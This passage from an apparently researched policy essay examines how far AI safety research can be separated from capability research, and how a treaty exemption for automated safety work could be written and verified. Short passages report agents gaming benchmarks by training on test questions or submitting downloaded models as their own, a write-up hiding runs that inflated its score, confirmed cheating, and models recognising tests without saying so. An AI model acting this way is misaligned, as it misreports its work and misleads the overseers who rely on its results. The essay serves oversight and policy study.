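Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the last two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

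| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Conversation that people would prefer | 79% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 78% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (compared with accuracy alone) | 20% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
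| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not being sycophantic | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked capability. A developer could improve its results on those just by training a bigger model, then present the improvement as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A negative correlation with capability means that more capable models did worse on a benchmark, so the problems it measures will not go away as models become more capable.

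The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later work broadly supports the main finding but makes the exact numbers look less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative. The clearest exceptions were refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. These two were distinct from capability, but a model that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as the grader than if both were meant to measure the same thing.

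Whether a test appears to measure safety or general capability can depend as much on how it is scored as on which benchmark is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models read records of an agent's actions and judge whether each was unsafe. Across 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.16 when they scored the same answers by how often a model recognised the safe records. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested.

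Some of the disagreement may reflect the difference between what models know and what they tend to do. Ren and colleagues noticed that ethical knowledge rose with capability while ethical conduct didn't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

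These figures compare different models, but a research project usually changes one model, so they don't measure a particular project's effect. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches the facts. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, but it may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare two methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good reason to choose benchmarks carefully, but a weaker reason to classify projects by them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a safety fund that pays only for projects whose correlation with capability is low enough. The fund would first need to measure each project's effect, which is a different and harder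 task than measuring correlations across models.

### Interpretability and evaluation

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because the field had no established benchmarks. It is among the safety research most likely to be separable from capability research, since examining a network doesn't make it more capable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) offers some direct evidence from image models. People gave more than 15,000 responses about what the internal features of six models detect and where. How understandable a model was did not correlate with its performance on any of the benchmarks examined. This suggests that models can be made easier to understand without making them more capable, though language models may differ.

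The findings of interpretability research are less confined to safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges such work by whether it guides decisions outside the field, and lists better performance as an intended benefit alongside improved safety. The probe in the weak-to-strong experiment shows how interpretability can improve performance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) deliberately uses interpretability to characterise training data and shape what a model learns from it. Even *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, covers how the statistics of the training data determine the order in which abilities appear, which would interest anyone choosing data for a more capable model.

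Evaluation is the other strong candidate for safety research that can be separated from capability research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that capability researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. A capability researcher would be pleased with a score of 99.9%, but an alignment researcher would want to study the 0.1% of cases that failed. A list of those failures is of limited help in building a more powerful model. If a developer trains a model against a test for deception, the most likely harm is that the test stops being informative.

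Tests of ability, by contrast, give capability researchers a target. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can post-train other models, and was built partly to study the risks of automated AI research. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was using the same test to measure a system designed to make agents better at post-training. Monitoring can also be turned to capability research. The language model that wrote penalties for Baldo and colleagues was doing a monitor's job of reading answers and spotting misbehaviour, but it became a capability method when they put its findings into the reward.

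### The same agents with a different target

PostTrainBench and Anthropic's August experiment are close enough to compare piece by piece. In both, an agent receives a small open model, a chip, access to the internet and the name of a benchmark, and then writes and runs its own training code to raise the score. Anthropic's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is also one of the agents compared in *TrainExplorer*. The main difference lies in the benchmark. Anthropic's agents worked on deception, sycophancy and the like, while Rank and colleagues used mathematics, coding, science and other tests of ability. (Their science test, GPQA, is the same one that Ren and colleagues had found in use as a benchmark for oversight research.)

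Suppose a laboratory wants to turn the August system into a capability project. The formula for scoring each benchmark could stay the same:

Share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If an agent raises a model's score on a deception test from 40% to 85%, it closes 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75, of the gap to a perfect score. If the laboratory replaces the deception test with a mathematics test and the agent makes the same improvement, the evaluator returns 0.75 again. The laboratory would also have to rewrite the agents' briefing and have them survey different literature, but it could keep the agents, the chips, the leaderboard, the training tools and nearly all the code.

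The August experiment checked whether a method damaged a model's abilities but set no limit on how much it could improve them. A method that made a model both more honest and better at mathematics would have passed. The results show little sign of hidden capability work. General knowledge scores held level or rose on eight of the ten problems and mathematics scores did so on seven, but instruction-following scores fell on all ten.

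Results from PostTrainBench suggest how much capability the altered system would produce. In March 2026, models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had released, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. However, the untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format. The agents did much better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own release, which had to be good at many other things too. Changing the target would therefore have given the laboratory models that were strong at some tasks, but not yet a better general model.

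### Whether automation favours capability research

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will favour capability research over alignment research, even if the same agents can do both, for three reasons. First, capability research has clear scores that agents can optimise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Second, alignment scores are easier to fake, because a model can behave well when it recognises a test, but it can't fake a solution to a problem that is too hard for it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, in which probes found internal signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Third, alignment has open conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people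 it answers to give conflicting instructions.

The August results count against the first reason, at least for problems that already have good tests, because the agents made progress on all ten. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the 36% on PostTrainBench, which tested older agents and used a released model as the standard, but nothing in them suggests that honesty is harder to optimise than mathematics once somebody has written the test. A second version of the August paper includes this qualification in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

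Lermen's point about faking holds up better. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, Yueh-Han and colleagues had to reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. An alignment score needs safeguards like these because there are easy ways to raise it without improving alignment. The model under test can't fake ability, but the agent doing the research can still fake a capability score. On PostTrainBench, agents sometimes trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own.

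The August experiment didn't touch the conceptual questions, and this is where Lermen's conclusion is strongest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents do measurable research ten times faster and don't help with the rest. If m is the measurable share, then:

Speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − m + m/10)

If 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research is measurable, capability research speeds up about 3.6 times and alignment research only about 1.6 times. Better tests that raised alignment's measurable share to 60% would increase its speedup to about 2.2 times. Capability research also has an unmeasured part, since Owen and Bye found agents poor at inventing a new training technique. So Lermen is probably right about the two fields as a whole and wrong about the well-characterised failures, on which agents already do well. Capability research's advantage also makes separation more valuable,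 because a developer that used agents only for alignment could give alignment research the larger speedup.

### How well each kind of work separates

| Kind of work | Separates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models for deception and other bad behaviour | Well | It changes no model, and a list of failures adds little ability |
| Repairing known misbehaviour in a small, fixed model | Well by result, not by method | The August repairs added little ability, but the same system can pursue any target |
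| Interpretability | Partly | Reading a network adds no ability, but the findings can guide training |
| Monitoring | Partly | A monitor's findings can become a training reward |
| Tests of ability | Partly | They reveal danger and also give developers a target |
| Preventing reward hacking during training | Not at all | The repair makes further training worthwhile |
| Human feedback and weak-to-strong training | Not at all | Success consists largely of better performance |
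| Building the automated researcher | Not at all | The same system can do both kinds of research |

The rating for repairs depends on which misbehaviour the developer chooses to repair. Sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks are good choices, because Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did no better, or did worse, on related tests. False statements are a poorer choice, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable.

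Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest putting more effort into what they call worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving owners finer control over their systems. Such work should be less useful for misuse than most alignment techniques. It might also be less useful for building products, although they don't make that claim.

The last row of the table is the most awkward for a developer that wants to automate only the separable work. Agents can test and repair models because developers have made them good at programming, running experiments and interpreting results. Making them better at alignment research mostly means improving those same skills.

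## How an exemption could be written

Safety and capability research overlap so much that any exemption for automated safety work will let through some capability work, block some safety work, or both. Under MAIM, an exemption might be just one state's announcement that it won't sabotage certain research. Under a treaty, it would be an article that both sides had signed. In either case, the exemption is of little use unless the rival, and not only the developer, believes in it.

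There is no agreed model for an exemption. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement that self-improving AI is a serious security risk, but no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The closest things to a draft are in proposals to slow AI down, a statement by an international group of scientists, and a model treaty. Together they suggest five forms an exemption could take.

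| Form of exemption | What it permits | Who decides | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Any automated research that aims at safety | The developer, unless somebody reviews its claims | Relabelling capability work |
| List of tasks | Named kinds of work, such as testing finished models | Whoever keeps the list | Splitting a forbidden project into permitted tasks |
| Human approval | Any project that a responsible person approves | The approver | Signing without understanding |
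| Cap on compute | Any safety research below a fixed amount of computing | Whoever sets the cap and meters the chips | Training a strong model within the cap |
| Ban on use in stronger models | Any safety research whose results stay out of the next model | Whoever controls the next training run | Using the results secretly, or saving them up |

### Declared purpose

An exemption by purpose is the easiest to write, and two recent American proposals also rely on distinguishing research by its purpose. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, would set risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research that makes further automation safer. Whether a project makes automation safer depends largely on its purpose. In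 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, which assumes that somebody can distinguish work on capabilities from work on risk prevention.

A company could gain a lot by relabelling capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers and to safety research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the proposal's example figures as 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves 5% for capability research. If a company used a fifth of its safety share for mislabelled capability research, it would double its compute for capability research, and four fifths of its safety work would still be genuine.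 In Gan's numerical scenario, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so capability research would go about 1.4 times as fast. A minimum share also gives companies a reason to stretch the definition of safety research, because they have to fill the quota.

AI Futures Project would ideally have the safety research done in the open. Openness is a fairly good safeguard, because a company gains less from disguising capability work as safety research if its competitors can read the results. It would also spread any capability gains, though a rival state might not object to that.

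Declarations have some value even without publication, because a whistleblower can contradict them and a government can punish false ones. But they can't screen out sincere safety work that also advances capability, as Christiano's work on human feedback did.

### A list of permitted tasks

A list can take the decision away from the developer. The most detailed text to work from is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Abecassis is the critic who argued that a recursion might finish before a rival could respond. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence,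 potentially for decades.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four categories: training methods that significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs, decentralised training, better fabrication of AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body sorts restricted research into Controlled work, which it monitors, and Banned work, which no party may conduct, fund, teach or publish. The body can redraw the boundary, but either of the two leading states can veto the change. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted.

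Neither the restricted nor the permitted subjects include alignment. Testing existing models for deception and reading their internal activity fall into none of the four categories, so both would be legal. Weak-to-strong training probably would not be legal, because a method that lets a model outperform its teacher can significantly increase the model's abilities. Whether preventing reward hacking would be legal depends on how much improvement counts as significant. An alternative text of *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, removes the significance requirement and restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency. It would cover even the modest gain in story writing that Baldo and colleagues achieved, though perhaps only as Controlled research.

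Article IV adds limits on the size of training runs. Runs below 10²² operations require no permission. Inspectors from both countries must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which may use only techniques on an official whitelist. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal, as is post-training above 10²³.

The lowest threshold leaves more room for alignment work than it may appear to. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach it, which equals more than 5,000 half-hour runs on one chip. The 1,601 half-hour attempts in Anthropic's August experiment would together have used less than a third of the allowance for one unmonitored run. This estimate excludes the longer runs on larger models. Light repairs to a very large model would also stay under the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with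 a trillion weights could train on about 1.7 billion fragments before anyone had to be told. Claude Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples for Opus 4.8 would almost certainly contain far fewer fragments than that.

The whitelist would be a bigger obstacle. A newly invented alignment technique can't be on it, so researchers could try it in small runs but not in medium-sized ones until the international body had added it. The draft does allow special permission for activities such as safety evaluations, even above the top threshold, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions training runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". Evaluations are easy to exempt, but it's unclear whether an inspector would count a new way of making a general-purpose model honest as narrow.

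None of these rules depends on whether a person or an AI system does the research, so the draft neither exempts nor forbids automated alignment research as such. Scher and colleagues concede that automating alignment might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. But they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones may be neither aligned nor controllable. They also wrote in 2025 that just running existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic has weakened that assumption, and so has weakened the case for the draft's emphasis on training rather than on what finished models do.

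Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to penalise violations. The international body could interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, including "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". An alignment laboratory fits that description very well. The article's alternative text also lets the body monitor researchers' whereabouts. These measures focus on people. The top companies have perhaps a few thousand technical staff, and copies of an AI system would be much harder to count.

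A determined developer could get around a list by dividing a forbidden project into tasks that each look legal. One group of agents might test a model for reasoning errors, another might study what causes them, and a third might build a tool that reasons better and label it as being for scientific discovery. A whitelist is harder to exploit in this way than a list of prohibitions because it forbids anything unlisted, but it also stops honest researchers from trying something new. With either kind of list, a state with a veto could hold up techniques that mainly helped its rival.

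### Human approval

In March 2024, scientists from several countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers making "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

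The statement contains no exception for safety research, but it allows an AI system to help build its successor for any reason if people approve and take part. Much work would also fall outside the rule. Agents could repair models much weaker than themselves, as they did in August, and GPT-5.6 Sol could probably post-train the smaller Luna. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, would need approval. It would presumably be allowed, because Anthropic's researchers had set the task and limited what Sonnet could change.

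"Assistance" must mean something beyond consent, but the statement doesn't specify how much help is enough. A person who presses a key to start a run has assisted it in some sense.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, took up the problem after a workshop with 20 participants. The group included researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities as well as Western institutes, which matters for a rule that both sides would have to accept. They admit that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear" and recommend four safeguards:

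1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even when agents do the work.
2. They should have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
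4. They should protect critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

Understanding and compute monitoring should be in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point where losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. Disclosure and security should be in place by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with limited compute and only a handful of ordinary technical staff. The group presents both thresholds as non-binding aids to discussion.

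Two of the safeguards bear directly on approval. Understanding how a model was made lets the approver make an informed decision, and compute monitoring helps enforce a refusal, because agents might otherwise run the experiment anyway. Clymer and colleagues add that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This is a demanding condition for any plan in which Agent N helps to certify Agent N+1. Disclosure does little to reassure a rival country, since developers report the risk only to their own government.

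Approval is meaningful only if the approver can refuse and has evidence not selected by the agents. Agents already leave out information an approver would need. In Owen and Bye's test, one write-up omitted the repeated runs that had inflated its score. IDAIS's statement has a separate red line against AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the dangers they pose.

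It also matters how much work each approval covers. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's August experiment would have taken one reviewer about 40 working weeks. A reviewer who approved the whole experiment in advance would have known almost nothing about what the agents went on to try. She could instead approve the goal, the budget and the target model, then inspect a random sample of attempts afterwards. Anthropic's monitors confirmed cheating in 39 attempts. A sample of 100 would have had a better than 90% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. But sampling can easily miss a rare fault, even one that could ruin a safety assessment. If there had been a single act of serious sabotage, the sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including it.

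It also matters whom the approver works for, because a developer's own employee may damage her career by delaying a release. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve a medium-sized run in writing after seeing all the code and data. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stronger idea from earlier proposals, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Such approvals would be more than a formality, but a hostile inspector could refuse sound safety work to slow the other side down, and the threat of retaliation in kind might be the only restraint.

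### A cap on compute

A cap avoids arguments about what research means by limiting how much of it a developer can do. Suppose an agreement exempts safety research that uses up to 20% of a company's chips, the share OpenAI promised its alignment team in 2023. The company has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the exempt chips deliver:

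0.20 × 100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Common estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the exemption would cover enough computing to train GPT-4 three times every quarter. Training has become more efficient since GPT-4, which is now an old model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that held for the four years after GPT-4's training, 6 × 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what took about 5 × 10²⁷ then.

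An exemption for a small percentage of a company's chips can still allow a lot of computation if the company has many chips. The exempt chips in the example would exceed MIRI's absolute limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. To stay below it for the full 90 days, the company could use only about 320 chips, or 0.3% of its stock. A limit on each run would not be enough by itself, because the company could do about 60 runs just under 10²⁴ in the same quarter and keep what it had learned from each.

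Even a very low cap would not stop capability research, so a cap is better at preventing people from training a dangerous model than from discovering how to train one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Many ideas that work at that scale fail in larger experiments, so a cap would still make it hard to find out which ones matter.

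A tight compute cap would also slow the research that the exemption is meant to allow. In Gan's scenario, which uses AI Futures Project's guesses rather than measurements, safety research halves the danger from a given model every 2.9 months if it has all of a laboratory's compute. Keeping the final model's risk under the proposed ceiling takes nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. A developer limited to a fifth of its chips would need longer. A generous cap would therefore help safety research, but it would also alarm rivals.

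*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that a government loses little by fixing the shares of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. That exception is large because safety and capability research overlap so much. The paper also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". An inspector might establish that a company had used 20,000 chips but not what it had used them for, so a cap still needs some rule about purpose or tasks.

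### A ban on using the results

The remaining form would allow the research but restrict how its findings are used. Agents could test, probe and repair existing models without limit, provided that nobody used the results to train a stronger model. This comes closest to targeting what a rival fears, since studying a frozen model does little to shift the balance of power until someone acts on the findings.

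Taken literally, the ban would defeat the developer's purpose of aligning the next, stronger model, so the rule would need a way to release findings. MIRI's whitelist could serve as one, because a technique may enter a monitored training run only after the international body has accepted it. The body would then have to decide which techniques add safety without adding much ability, so it would face the classification problem again at release. The decision would still be easier at that stage, because officials would be judging a finished method with measured effects rather than a proposal.

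The American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a partial precedent in domestic law. As Scher and colleagues note, it lets the government forbid inventors to disclose, publish or even use their own inventions. But a patent office knows what the invention is, whereas a rival would have to detect an idea inside a competitor's training code. An engineer who remembers a forbidden result can also reach it again by a route that appears innocent.

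A developer could also obey the ban and save its findings to use once the ban ended. If its agents improved efficiency at the historical rate of threefold a year, two years of unused results would cut the compute needed for a given model ninefold on the day the agreement ended. Publishing the results to all parties would share that advantage but also spread the danger.

### Biological weapons: an exemption without inspectors

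States have exempted protective research from weapons bans before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing or holding biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The Convention sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

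The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts. At about the time it joined, it greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its real medical work provided cover, since the same fermenters and expertise could be used for medicine or weapons.

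In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the explanation for over a decade. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American specialists visited several sites in 1991, their hosts said the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

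A large state programme hid behind a declared purpose for well over a decade before an insider exposed it, which is strong evidence against an exemption that relies on declared purpose alone. Honest programmes can look suspicious too. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to understand the threat. American officials considered this defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the treaty. Alignment researchers do something similar when they train a model to deceive so that they can practise catching it.

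States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. An AI company would probably make the same complaints.

### Chemical weapons: quantities, places and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also exempts protective work by purpose but adds limits that inspectors can measure. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with the greatest potential as weapons and few peaceful uses, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. A state may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, within these limits:

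| Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total a state may hold at any time | 1 tonne |
| Total it may acquire in a year | 1 tonne |
| Main production site | One small-scale facility |
| Largest reaction vessel at that site | 100 litres |
| Production at one further site for protective purposes | 10 kg a year |
| Production at each other approved site for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year |
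| Laboratory production for those uses that needs no declaration | Under 100 g a year |

States must declare the small-scale facility and open it to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The one-tonne limit works because protection requires far smaller amounts than war. Grams or kilograms are enough to test a gas mask or an antidote, while Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. A state that slightly exceeded the limit would gain very little on a battlefield.

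The Convention also required states to declare their old production plants. Scher and colleagues count 97, most of which have now been verifiably destroyed. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept chemical weapons that it had not declared. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not added to the Convention's schedules until 2020. The Convention already banned the attack, because its general ban covers any toxic chemical with a forbidden purpose. Lists and quantity limits therefore work best as additions to a broad rule about purpose, and they do little against a use that needs only a few grams.

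### Where the comparison fails for software

The most serious difference is that protective work with chemicals needs thousands of times less material than war does, while safety research doesn't reliably need less compute than capability research. AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, while half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites needed fewer than eight chips. A limit low enough to prevent useful capability research would stop much of the safety research first. A rule like the one-tonne limit therefore can't separate the two kinds of research, although a limit on large training runs can still prevent some of the worst outcomes.

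Chemicals also stay where they are put, and a state that uses up its tonne has to make more. But anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, and a discovery may be short enough to write down in a paragraph. Compute is the closest thing to a measurable quantity, but using it produces weights and knowledge that a later inspection can't remove, so a developer that obeyed its cap would still accumulate results from one quarter to the next.

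A chemical plant's equipment limits what it can make, and refitting it takes time. But a company can switch a cluster of chips from safety to capability research by changing a few lines of code, as the similarity between PostTrainBench and Anthropic's August experiment suggests. Scher and colleagues propose a limit similar to the 100-litre vessel. The connections between chips would be fast enough to run finished models but too slow to train large ones. This would suit research that only examines models, but it would obstruct the post-training in which most alignment work takes place.

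The danger of a listed item also changes faster in software. A training run that is harmless today may produce a dangerous model once methods improve, whereas VX will be as poisonous in ten years as it is now. If efficiency triples each year, a developer under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations could after three years train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Under the MIRI draft, the international body can adjust the thresholds, and emergency changes can last up to 30 days before the leading states must approve them. Rivals would then have to renegotiate the exemption about as often as the technology changed.

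Finally, a gas mask protects its owner and can't be used as a weapon, whereas successful alignment research produces a powerful model that follows its owner's instructions, which may be what the rival fears.

A drafter could still copy the way the Chemical Weapons Convention combines several limits. The exemption might let AI systems study and repair existing models at declared sites, set an absolute cap on each training run, and keep new techniques out of larger runs until inspectors from both sides had released them. It would also have to specify whether the agents doing the research could be upgraded. The MIRI draft already contains most of the necessary mechanisms. The developer would give up the freedom to align its next model at its own pace, and the rival would have to accept that people would leave the site knowing some of the new ideas.

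## What a rival could verify

An exemption for automated safety research would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that the developer was complying. What the rival must find out depends on the exemption's terms. To check a cap on compute, it must know where the developer keeps its chips and how much the developer uses them. To check a limit on training, it must also know whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. If the exemption requires human approval, the rival must find out whether people really direct the research. If the exemption depends on purpose, the rival must find out whether the research aims at safety.

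| Question | How well a rival could answer it today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Well for large data centres, poorly for small ones | From outside, a small cluster looks like an ordinary building |
| How much does the developer use them? | Roughly, with access to the site | Electricity use is a loose guide to computation |
| Do they train or run models? | Well in early tests | Nobody has shown that the methods work across a real data centre |
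| Do people direct the research? | Partly, with access to staff and records | A signature doesn't prove understanding |
| Is its aim safety? | Poorly | The same agents and methods serve both aims |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check on each other. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which states could set up with fairly little preparation, rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and much automated research is far smaller.

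### Where the chips are

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

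Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared data centres. That seems right for the giant sites where companies train frontier models, but too optimistic for smaller ones. At the processing speed assumed earlier for a compute cap, 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft treaty's absolute limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Below about a megawatt, the load does not stand out from those of ordinary commercial customers. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

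Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total. They think around a million chips may have no traceable owner. They would not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were actively concealing it.

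Hendrycks and colleagues would require chip sellers to record each recipient and resale. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that the chips had stayed where their owner declared them. Chips could also report their own location, accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by timing signals from several known landmarks. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

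*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established method and remote video inspection as relatively established. It suggests using these inspections to enforce American export controls now, which would also test them for a later international agreement. But inspections can only confirm what is at known sites, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem in verifying limits on AI research. A developer that wants an exemption for its declared site may therefore have to respond to suspicions about places it doesn't own.

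### How much the developer uses them

An electricity meter can show whether a hall full of chips is busy or idle, but it is much worse at showing how many operations the chips have performed, because different work uses different amounts of energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that total energy use sets only a weak limit on how much computation was done if the operator is trying to mislead the inspector. A rival could check a cap on the number of chips more easily than a cap on operations, especially if the exempt chips had their own building and meter.

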